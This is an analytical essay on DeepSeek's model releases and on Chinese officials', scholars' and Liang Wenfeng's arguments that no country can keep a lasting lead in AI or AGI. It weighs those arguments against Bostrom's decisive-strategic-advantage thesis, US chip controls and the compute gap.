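# DeepSeek and the Chinese argument that no country can monopolize a lead in AI

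## AI leads, decisive advantage and the DeepSeek releases

The hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, in 2023. In January 2025 it released R1, a language model that performed almost as well as the best American ones, and let anyone download it. Since then Chinese officials, scholars and engineers have argued that no country can monopolize a lead in AI, because rivals can train models cheaply, build on published ones and reproduce a leader's results soon after they appear. Some of them conclude that even the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks, would not dominate the others for long. Western critics answer that computing power still determines who leads, and that a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI begins to speed up its own development.

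Much of this disagreement depends on what a lead in AI consists of, and understanding that requires a rough idea of how companies make AI systems.

### Training, running and copying a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behavior depends on a very long list of numbers, the weights, which start out random. Developers feed the program text from books, websites and computer code, have it predict each next fragment, and measure the error. They then adjust the weights slightly to make its predictions more accurate. After trillions of predictions, the program writes fluently and has absorbed much of the text's content. In a later stage, developers reward it for good answers, for instance on math problems whose solutions a computer can check. The weights stay fixed after training. The model then writes a reply one fragment at a time, passing the user's text through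 the weights again for each fragment.

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train, test and run AI models. They usually measure it in operations, chips or chip-hours. Training a model takes a large amount of compute once, running it takes more for as long as people use it, and researchers need still more to try out ideas. A company can therefore use less compute for training and still run short. Yasir Atalan made this point about R1 in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Atalan expected the compute needed to answer users to hold back Chinese AI services abroad more than the compute needed for training.

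The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached at a given time. Outsiders can test only what companies release, so the frontier they measure may be lower than the real one. The lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level of capability. It differs from a gap in test scores, since a few points on a hard test can represent a month's work or a year's.

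Followers have several ways to shorten the lag. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter these open-weight models. Owners of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, but competitors can still benefit through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Fast following means reproducing a leader's result soon after it appears, at lower cost.

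Open weights also let other developers keep training a model after its release. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared official releases with versions that others had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. The benefit was largest for small models and shrank with model size, so the finding is least relevant to frontier models.

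### Decisive strategic advantage

The belief that being first in AI could let one actor dominate all rivals can be traced fairly precisely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, part of a summary of the book by KatjaGrace (2014), defines the term as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination".

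Bostrom observed that in past technological races the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the period in which machines pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If it takes decades, a project one year behind goes through it alongside the leader, but if it takes weeks, the leader may finish before anyone else has started. He added that a second project could begin its own takeoff before the first had finished and still be far less capable at the critical moment, because progress might keep accelerating.

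Suppose that a follower trails the leader by six months. If capability, on some suitable scale, doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the same six-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 64.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano was an early critic of the argument. In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, he wrote that new technologies normally spread through the whole world. He argued that a small group that hoards an invention will do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the invention more than makes up for the group's small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

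That number is much smaller for a country. A state that produces a quarter of the world's output would match all the others combined if its output tripled and theirs stayed the same. The others might grow too, and output is not the same as military power. Still, the strongest objection in the case of a laboratory is much weaker in the case of the United States or China.

Grace also objected that the copies of an AI could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone dominance, if different people controlled them. Publishing a model's weights disperses control in this way, but only for the models that companies choose to publish.

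### From philosophy to Congress

Bostrom was writing about a project, which might be a company or a small team, but the debate in Washington was about nations. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared and called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Several people from the same circle of research institutes then took posts in the Biden administration, which restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

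After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Two essays published in 2024 brought these beliefs to a wider public. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, deny rivals key chips, and use the resulting military and economic superiority to win concessions from authoritarian states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat the Chinese Communist Party to AGI.

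Transformer argues that AI companies promoted the race because it served them, and its evidence that particular ideas had influence is mostly about who knew and funded whom. The Commerce Department justified the October 2022 rules by citing China's military modernization and human rights abuses. Fear of a decisive advantage was one of several motives, and probably a stronger one after ChatGPT's release than before.

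The idea appeared in its plainest form in an official document on 19 November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All twelve commissioners approved the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal includes long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating, which gives an order top priority in American defense procurement. The commissioners described AGI in a single sentence both as at least equal to human ability in every cognitive domain and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description is of a more capable system, and Bostrom's argument requires that one.

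*U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reports the reasoning of Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. This is a weaker claim than Bostrom's. Britain, for example, gained enormously from industrializing first but never dominated all its rivals.

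The Trump administration still described AI as a race but tied it less closely to AGI. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said winning would mean that the world runs on American technology. A lead in this sense is market share, which a country can keep or gradually lose.

### The two meanings of 通用人工智能

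Whether China has been racing toward the same goal depends partly on how one translates 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The first two characters can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so an official who calls for developing it may want a machine with the full range of human abilities or just AI that is useful for many jobs.

Specialists disagree about whether the Chinese term for "AGI" means the same thing as the English one. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that there is very little doubt it does. A colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularized "AGI" in English, proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. In the thousands of Chinese documents their team has studied, writers use the two terms interchangeably and often print "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.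 But CSET's own translation of an interview by Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, includes a note that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition.

The Chinese government's use of the term 通用人工智能 has changed over time. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, first endorsed developing it in an April 2023 meeting readout, according to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The state-run *Economic Daily* explained the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which is more than a versatile tool but still short of human ability. In March 2026, the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's program to 2030, called for exploring paths to 通用人工智能 and, separately, for advancing "general-purpose large models".

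Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this separation makes the older, harmless reading hard to sustain. Contributors to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) still disagreed, with Paul Triolo translating the phrase as "artificial general intelligence" and Johanna Costigan as "general-purpose AI". Qian's reading of the wording is more convincing, since the planners probably wouldn't have listed the same thing twice. But "explore" is a cautious verb, and a government can want AGI without believing that whoever builds it first will dominate the rest. The translation therefore shows that Beijing hopes to build AGI, but not how much it thinks a lead would be worth.

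### Chip controls and Chinese releases, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most such chips, responded with the H800, a version that stayed within the limits. The United States banned H800 sales to China in October 2023 and added further restrictions in 2024. By then Chinese companies had already bought H800s, and Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek relied on them for the two models that made it famous.

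DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and mainly specialists noticed. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, with open weights under a license that allows almost any use. Around the same time, three other Chinese laboratories announced models they said could match o1, then OpenAI's leading model for step-by-step reasoning. In the CSIS analysis, Atalan thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the timing, but offered no evidence beyond the timing itself.

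On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. DeepSeek had reported training costs far below those of American firms, and investors feared that developers would now need fewer chips. Commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Atalan disagreed because DeepSeek still depended on American-designed hardware. He also expected cheaper AI to increase demand for chips. The fall is good evidence of how much R1 surprised investors, but it doesn't reliably show how far China was behind.

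Chinese companies have kept up the pace since. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and previewed V4 on 24 April 2026. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported that V4 had "full support" from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, judged V4 to be almost on the frontier, at a fraction of the price.

On 17 July the startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. The company called it the largest open-weight model in the world and said it performed close to Anthropic's Fable, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, so outsiders could then run the model themselves.

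On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash, again with open weights. The company said that this smaller model outperformed V4 Pro, the flagship it had released less than five months earlier, and that it would retire V4 Pro.

The DeepSeek releases show that Chinese companies have kept competing under the chip controls, but not how far behind they are or how much that hurts them. The dispute is about how long a lead can last and whether a short one could be decisive. The leader has more compute, but its followers can learn from published weights, research papers and the outputs of the leader's models. Someone who thinks China is only months behind may still worry about what the leader could do in that time, if AI is about to accelerate its own development. It is also consistent to expect a lead of years and doubt that it would let any country dominate a large, nuclear-armed rival.

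## The argument as Chinese officials and scholars make it

Chinese officials and scholars have made their case in pieces, at press conferences and in editorials, columns and essays. Few of them state all of it. The whole argument has five steps:

1. Efficient methods make a strong model cheap enough for a company with modest funds and less advanced chips to build.
2. Published weights and papers spread each advance around the world.
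3. Other developers soon copy the advance and improve on it.
4. A lead in AI is therefore short.
5. The first country to reach AGI would therefore not dominate the others for long.

The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth alone, because even a short lead could be decisive in a fast takeoff. This problem doesn't arise for most of the Chinese officials and scholars, who stop at the fourth step or earlier. They talk about monopoly and blockade far more than about AGI.

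### Blockade and breakthrough

Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and a member of the Politburo, gave the best-known version of the argument on 7 March 2025. At his annual press conference, the state broadcaster CGTN asked him about DeepSeek and technological competition with the United States. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official text, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025), he placed DeepSeek in a line of Chinese achievements that began with the atomic bomb, missiles and satellites. He said foreigners had tried to suppress Chinese science throughout, but "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". He added that a "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's term for strict controls on a few critical technologies, could not suppress innovation.

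Wang was talking about whether a blockade works, not how long a lead lasts. The blockade eventually failed, but China didn't test its first atomic bomb until 1964, nineteen years after the United States, and a leader in AI could do a great deal in that time.

Di Dongsheng is a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing who is often in contact with government ministries. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he argues that badly designed American sanctions led China to build its own supply chain. He takes China's refusal of the weakened chips that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market as a sign that the two sides have reached a stalemate. He thinks China will probably go on the offensive in chips within five years.

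Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more careful than Wang. In a 2026 interview with the Chinese news site Guancha, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, Cai said Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed that chip controls had not stopped Chinese models from approaching the frontier. But Cai also pointed out that K3 trails the strongest closed American models, according to its own technical report, and denied that pressure automatically makes China stronger. Cai expects higher costs first, then domestic substitutes, and a leap in capability only after a long time, if at all. In Cai's view, the pressure could make the gap permanent if Chinese companies duplicate each other's work or settle for poor substitutes.

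### From cheap models to short leads

Qi Dapeng, a professor at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a commentary in March 2025 with the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, a Singaporean institute where he had been a visiting fellow. In *DeepSeek*, Qi (2025) argues that American companies had used capital, data and chips to protect their monopoly. DeepSeek then built V3 on mid-tier H800 chips, at a cost he puts at $5.58 million, and made it available to everyone. He expects this to lead to a multipolar order in which no country controls AI.

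Qi never mentions AGI, and his evidence for the multipolar order is weak. He gives no sources for the quotations he relies on. He also asked Grok 3, an American chatbot, how AI would develop, and it predicted a world split between the United States and China. When he asked what would happen if China put cooperation first, it predicted a multipolar world. Chatbots' answers tend to follow the premise of the question, so the second answer adds no evidence for his view.

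The editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, a journal influential among Chinese liberal intellectuals, drew a similar lesson from DeepSeek in 2025. Lu translated and summarized their editorial in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI*. The editors wrote that DeepSeek's modest budget proved that "technological progress is not the exclusive domain of monopolies", and that its open models had forced large companies to rethink a strategy based on capital and intellectual property. By monopolists they mean companies and their investors, with Peter Thiel as the chief example. We can't infer whether one country can stay ahead of another from the fact that a small firm can catch a big one, since the leading country has small firms too. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who published the translation, found some of the editorial's comparisons overly crude.

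The most detailed version is a February 2025 column on Guancha by Xiong Jie and the Brazilian scholar Sergio Amadeu, *DeepSeek为什么要开源* ("Why does DeepSeek open its source?"). Xiong and Amadeu note that DeepSeek charged 16 yuan per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), when ChatGPT charged up to 438. These are prices for using a model, so they are better evidence that DeepSeek's models are cheap to run than that a newcomer could afford to train one. But open models spare others much of the cost of training, and the column reports that India and Indonesia had already begun to build on DeepSeek's models.

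Xiong and Amadeu concede more than Qi does. They reject the idea that the fall in Nvidia's shares marked the end of American leadership, and say that AI still depends on advanced chips and that open models don't come with the data centers needed to run them. But they think it is only a matter of time before China catches up, partly because chipmaking is approaching physical limits, which slow the leader but not the follower. This is a reasonable argument about the quality of chips, but it doesn't apply to their number. The United States could keep buying more of them, for instance for Stargate, the $500 billion data center project that the column describes.

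There is also a gap between the second step and the third. As Di observes, Chinese companies publish their models while American ones increasingly keep theirs closed, so Chinese openness doesn't bring the American leader's results to China. To get those results, Chinese developers need published research, distillation or people who have worked at the leading companies.

Huang Ping, who teaches public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, describes how openness helped China before 2020. In a September 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he recalls that Chinese companies stayed close behind American ones by using Nvidia's chips and open American software such as Google's TensorFlow. He thinks other countries can withhold technologies but cannot block access to the science behind them.

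Huang also gives the clearest statement of the fourth step. He writes that the United States used to be a generation ahead, but that since 2024 the two countries have been in the same generation and have differed only in performance, software and industry. He calls this a stalemate and thinks neither side is likely to dominate the other in the near future. But he doesn't say how long a generation is, so his claim could be true whether the lag is a few months or more than a year.

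### The step from short leads to AGI

Xiong and Amadeu report that American technology leaders such as Elon Musk believe AGI is near, and that the United States would have unassailable hegemony if it got there first. They reply that neither ChatGPT nor DeepSeek shows any sign of approaching AGI, and that there is no evidence of any other research doing so. They don't dispute that reaching AGI first would bring hegemony, and their column doesn't explain why it would be safe to come second if they are wrong about the timing. They were also judging the models of February 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

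Di comes closest to the fifth step. He describes the American hope that a model will equal the best experts in every field, combine their knowledge, speed up its own evolution and then crush the other side. His first answer is that this moment may never arrive, because AI may come ever closer to it without reaching it. But a system that came very close might be powerful enough anyway. His second answer is that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are pursuing AGI too, and by doing so in the open they are "continuously thwarting the monopolistic ambitions" of American companies. This extends the argument about open models to AGI, but Di doesn't say what would happen if an American company reached AGI first and published nothing.

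The Asia Society, an American institution, has published a much plainer statement of the fifth step. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin argues that AI development has no finish line, and that AGI would be a rapidly changing ecosystem that competitors can and will replicate. He points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But four years would be an enormous lead in AI, so the comparison supports his argument only if a monopoly on AGI would be as hard to exploit as the nuclear one was.

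Some Chinese scholars attach more importance to leading in AI than the five-step argument would suggest. Huang writes that whoever masters the core of AI first may set the rules of the digital world, and compares this with the hegemony Britain gained from the steam engine. He still thinks an outright winner is unlikely.

In a chapter on military AI, Qi Haotian warns of a more direct danger, that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. He is describing a possibility, and doesn't claim that a small lead in language models would bring it about. The chapter appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

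Researchers at Fudan have also introduced Chinese readers to a report on AGI strategy by RAND, an American research organization. Yuan (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, highlights the report's point that China and the United States both want to avoid a future in which they can no longer determine their own course. That concern makes sense only if such a future is possible, though the threat may come from the technology as well as from a rival.

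### "Cannot" and "must not"

Chinese leaders often demand that no country monopolize AI, rather than predict that none can. Premier Li Qiang treated a monopoly as possible when he warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, reports that Li also complained of monopolistic control and warned of a chip shortage and restrictions on the exchange of talent.

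Xi Jinping made the same kind of statement at the conference a year later, saying in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (Xi, 2026). The Chinese text also says "should not" (不应该), so the translators didn't soften a claim that AI could not be dominated by one country. He also spoke of the need to avoid a new historical injustice in AI, which would be a strange concern if no country could keep others out.

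Wang made both claims in his answer of March 2025. He said that high fences cannot stop Chinese innovation and that nobody should use science and technology to put up an iron curtain. There is little point in forbidding a monopoly on AI if nobody can achieve one, so the two claims fit together best if they concern different countries. China has the engineers, the industry and the market to resist exclusion, while many poorer countries do not.

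Huang regards China and the United States as the only two countries able to compete fully in AI. So even if the "cannot" argument is right that no single country can monopolize AI, these two could still dominate it together, and for everyone else AI would remain the exclusive game Li described.

The demand for sharing also helps China win friends and customers. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that, the day before his speech, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the popularity of Chinese open models gives China a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on its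 technology.

Di openly recommends that the state use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad, at a loss if necessary, and describes this as grabbing land. If the plan worked, it would weaken an American monopoly by giving China a dominant position.

China could also stop releasing its models openly. Schaefer notes speculation that Chinese companies will stop publishing their best models as training becomes more expensive and the models more dangerous. She thinks, though, that Xi's speech shows Beijing isn't ready to give up openness yet. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, mentions press reports that restrictions on access to Chinese open models may be coming. If those restrictions are introduced, the second step of the argument will be much weaker for countries that rely on the models.

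Beijing had a good opportunity in September 2026 to say that being first in AI would not matter. Dario Amodei had published an essay that called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked for continued limits on chip sales. President Trump remarked the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins". Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, quote the reply of Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, who condemned fearmongering and vicious competition and called for cooperation. He didn't dispute that a winner would gain lasting power. This is weak evidence, since spokesmen rarely argue about theory, but it is consistent with the other official statements.

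### Value from use rather than from the frontier

Another Chinese reason for doubting that the first country to AGI would dominate concerns how widely countries use AI, rather than how long a lead lasts. If AI is like electricity, countries gain wealth and power by using it in factories, hospitals and offices. A country with the best model could then gain less than one that used slightly worse models more widely. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, in American Affairs, identifies *AI Superpowers* (2018), by the Taiwanese entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, as the best-known version of this idea. Lee wrote that after a fundamental breakthrough, the engineers who apply it soon matter more than the elite researchers who made it.

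Chinese policy follows this argument. In August 2025 the State Council published its AI Plus plan, which aims to integrate AI into 70 percent of six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. American Affairs notes that the plan mentions neither competition nor the United States. The percentages are best treated as signs of what the government wants, because it is unclear what integrating AI into 70 percent of an area such as science would mean.

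Huang bases a strategy on this idea. He argues that China is weak at original breakthroughs (going "from 0 to 1") but strong at turning existing inventions into cheap products on a large scale (going "from 1 to 10"). He therefore wants China to stop spending heavily on basic research and to have government and state-owned companies buy AI. In his view, America aims to win, but "not losing" would be enough for China. He also criticizes the "blind" confidence of some Chinese experts and says that most of the country's industries are still at a medium level of technology.

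Di believes data and revenue will decide the contest, and that most of both will come from the six billion people outside China and the United States. In China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026), Wang Jian, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and of China's top political advisory body, suggests asking which country's AI contributes more to the world instead of speaking of a contest. He expects China to contribute through open source.

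Analysts in Washington take the strategy seriously. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the same congressional commission that had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, describes a cycle in which low prices and open weights attract users, their use leads to better models, and better models attract more users. By March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That number reflects Qwen's popularity with developers but doesn't measure how much any economy has gained from it.

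One reason to be suspicious of this view is that China had little choice. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their focus on efficiency partly to necessity. Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered. Chinese officials and scholars therefore have an obvious motive to say that other contests matter more, though they may still be right.

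Cai wants China to compete with the United States at the frontier of AI. Cai notes that private investors put about 23 times as much into AI in the United States as in China in 2025, although the figure omits Chinese government funds. Cai thinks the two countries are becoming more alike, with the Americans working harder on industrial uses and the Chinese on frontier models and chips.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with electricity is that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of adapting itself to a factory or a hospital, whereas people took decades to redesign their factories around electricity. The country with the best AI might then also be the quickest to put it to use, at least where machines and regulations allowed it. The case for putting adoption ahead of frontier development is strong as long as AI needs skilled people to apply it. It therefore depends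 a good deal on the other Chinese reason for doubt, that AGI is not near.

### Whether Beijing pursues AGI at all

It is unclear whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, set out the arguments in early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a skeptic. The believer cited the Politburo's endorsement of 通用人工智能 in 2023 and the Bank of China's promise to provide a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years.

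The skeptic replied that *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, had explained the Politburo's term as AI that can do several kinds of task. An industry ministry program that named AGI as a focus envisioned data centers with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The bank's money was to be spread over robots, new materials and much else. ChinaTalk judged the skeptic's case stronger, at least as it applied to the government, because it found no central project and no sign that senior officials expected AGI soon.

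Beijing's statements about diffusion are a poor guide to what the leading Chinese laboratories are trying to do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls it the ultimate goal. In June 2026 DeepSeek planned to make every department at least twice as large, with the aim of becoming a leader in AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). The startup Zhipu intended to spend the proceeds of its stock market listing on pursuing AGI.

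The government's position has also become less clear. Lu Chuanying, a political scientist at Tongji University in Shanghai, writes in the Tsinghua collection that China's strategic documents do not explicitly refer to AGI, but the wording of the new Five-Year Plan makes that hard to accept. Lu does call AGI a strategic asset. In Lu's account, China treats it as a capability to build into the whole economy, while the United States treats it as the ultimate goal of innovation. The Chinese approach is steadier, but coordination takes more resources and nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come.

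American Affairs concludes that Beijing hasn't settled on a single approach, and gives new reasons to think officials are taking superintelligence seriously. In his July 2026 speech, Xi mentioned the danger of losing control of AI. Arcesati knows of no earlier time he mentioned that risk for AI specifically, though she doubts he meant what Western researchers mean by it.

This uncertainty makes the official silence about the fifth step hard to interpret. Chinese leaders may be confident that the United States could not dominate by reaching AGI first, or they may expect AGI to be so distant that they have not had to decide whether it could. The second explanation fits the policies of 2025 better, and it would mean that their view could change quickly if they came to think AGI was close.

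## What Liang Wenfeng and other Chinese insiders say about the gap

Chinese officials and scholars cite DeepSeek more than any other company when they argue that nobody can monopolize AI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, agrees with only part of their argument. He thinks rivals can copy any technical lead, but also that China is well behind, that a chip shortage keeps it there, and that a country can't rely on copying forever. Several other people who build Chinese models are more pessimistic than he is, and at least one is more optimistic.

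### Liang before R1

In July 2024, six months before R1, Liang gave an interview to Waves, a publication of the Chinese business site 36Kr. The interviewer asked whether rivals would copy a model design that DeepSeek had published in May. In ChinaTalk's translation, he replied that with disruptive technologies, "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, that competitors could not easily copy its team's know-how and habits of working together, and that researchers enjoyed seeing others follow their work.

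Liang qualified this later in the interview. "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost," he said, and gave Nvidia's chips as an example. Anyone could reproduce them in theory, he argued, but a newcomer would have to build a team from nothing while Nvidia moved on to the next generation, so the company's real protection was "quite wide". Liang's principle is therefore consistent with a short lead in models and a long one in the chips that train them.

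Liang worried most about chips. When asked about raising capital, he said the problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips to China, and had never been money. Eight months later, Wang Yi presented DeepSeek as proof that blockades lead to breakthroughs. Liang had not made that claim. He described the blockade only as an obstacle, and said DeepSeek had done well in spite of it.

In mid-2024, Liang also did not think that Chinese developers were especially efficient. He estimated that even the best Chinese methods needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training techniques, and that learning less from the same data doubled the requirement again, to four times as much. Chinese developers also had fewer chips. DeepSeek was trying to close this efficiency gap, and R1 suggests that it made progress.

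Liang added that people often said Chinese AI was one or two years behind, but the real gap was between originality and imitation. For thirty years, he said, Chinese companies had waited for others to invent things and then made money from applying them. If that didn't change, China would always be a follower. Huang Ping's advice is nearly the opposite: spend less on basic research and concentrate on turning existing inventions into cheap products. Both men think followers can catch up with a given model, but Liang doubts they can ever get ahead that way.

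### The leaked investor meeting

Liang's later views are known mostly from a document that DeepSeek has not confirmed. In May 2026 the company completed its first round of outside funding, which raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) according to Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China. Liang also spoke to investors online for about four hours, and a supposed transcript of the meeting began to circulate on 23 July. The Low Down, a newsletter of the consultancy Momentum Works, translated part of it and warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording.

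The transcript is probably genuine. *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) had already described the "four-hour meeting" in June. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread, which would be an odd reaction to an obvious fake. The newsletter writer Linas points out that the profit margin in the transcript, roughly six times the cost of computing, fits the 545 percent that DeepSeek published in 2025, though a forger could have looked that up. The exact wording is less reliable because speech recognition software garbled parts of it, including the names of some rival models.

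*DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports Liang's estimate of the lag as six to 18 months, but he seems to have been less consistent than that. In the Chinese transcript, he puts the lag at 12 months, then at 12 to 18, then at 6 to 12. He then says that "simply put" China is two years behind and does the job with a twentieth of America's compute. A sentence later, he says one to two years. At another point, he tells investors that Chinese models might replace foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026, as long as AI keeps developing as it is now. Liang was talking freely for hours, and the range of six to 18 months is a loose estimate rather than a measurement.

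Liang was much more consistent about the cause of the gap. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he said, according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He thought that China had nearly as many gifted people as the United States, and that where its researchers were weaker, it was because they had less compute for experiments and so learned less. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.

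Liang used model size to show what the shortage meant. Many large models use, or "activate", only some of their weights for each fragment of text. DeepSeek's V4 Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights at a time. Liang believed that the largest American model activated about 800 billion, more than ten times as many, though this was presumably a guess, since American companies don't usually publish such figures. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all 50 billion yuan, and couldn't afford to run it either, so it would do its research on models that activated tens of billions of weights and move to larger ones when it had more chips.

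The smaller V4.1 Flash fits this plan. DeepSeek says the Flash base model matches V4 Pro's while activating far fewer weights. That is progress in efficiency, but DeepSeek is comparing the model with its own earlier work, and the result doesn't show how a model ten times larger would perform.

Liang wanted to cut the lag to six months or even three, while still using a fraction of the American compute. He thought Chinese companies might overtake in a few chosen areas, but said that overtaking across the board was unrealistic as long as the difference in compute remained an order of magnitude. He expected chip production to hold China back for about three more years.

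### Only time and cost

Asked about the AI industry at the meeting, Liang made a point about profit. Between companies that build large models, he said in The Low Down's translation, "the gap is only two things: time and cost". He said that with so many companies able to build similar models, none could charge far more than its costs for long, and those that controlled their costs would earn somewhat more than those that didn't. The remark sounds like the Chinese argument that no country can monopolize a lead in AI, but it was about competition between companies.

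Elsewhere in the transcript he extended this into a general argument against monopoly. AI might grow to 10 or 20 percent of the economy, he said, and nobody would let one company keep that much. A company that tried to take 5 percent of the world's output would lose to one willing to accept 1 percent, which would lose to one willing to accept 0.1 percent, and so on until the share was too small to sustain a company. He said OpenAI had at first believed it could monopolize the world, but had since faced one challenger after another.

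This is a good argument about prices when several sellers offer nearly the same thing. It doesn't work if one seller has something the others can't make, which is what people who fear a decisive advantage have in mind. And most of the rivalry Liang described was among American companies. He expected Anthropic's advantage in coding to fade and OpenAI and Google to take turns at the top, so the leading company could change every few months and still be American.

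The word "only" also makes the gap sound smaller than he thought it was. In 2024 he had used the same two words, time and cost, to explain why Nvidia was so hard to catch. In 2026 he told investors that being a few months earlier or later made a real difference.

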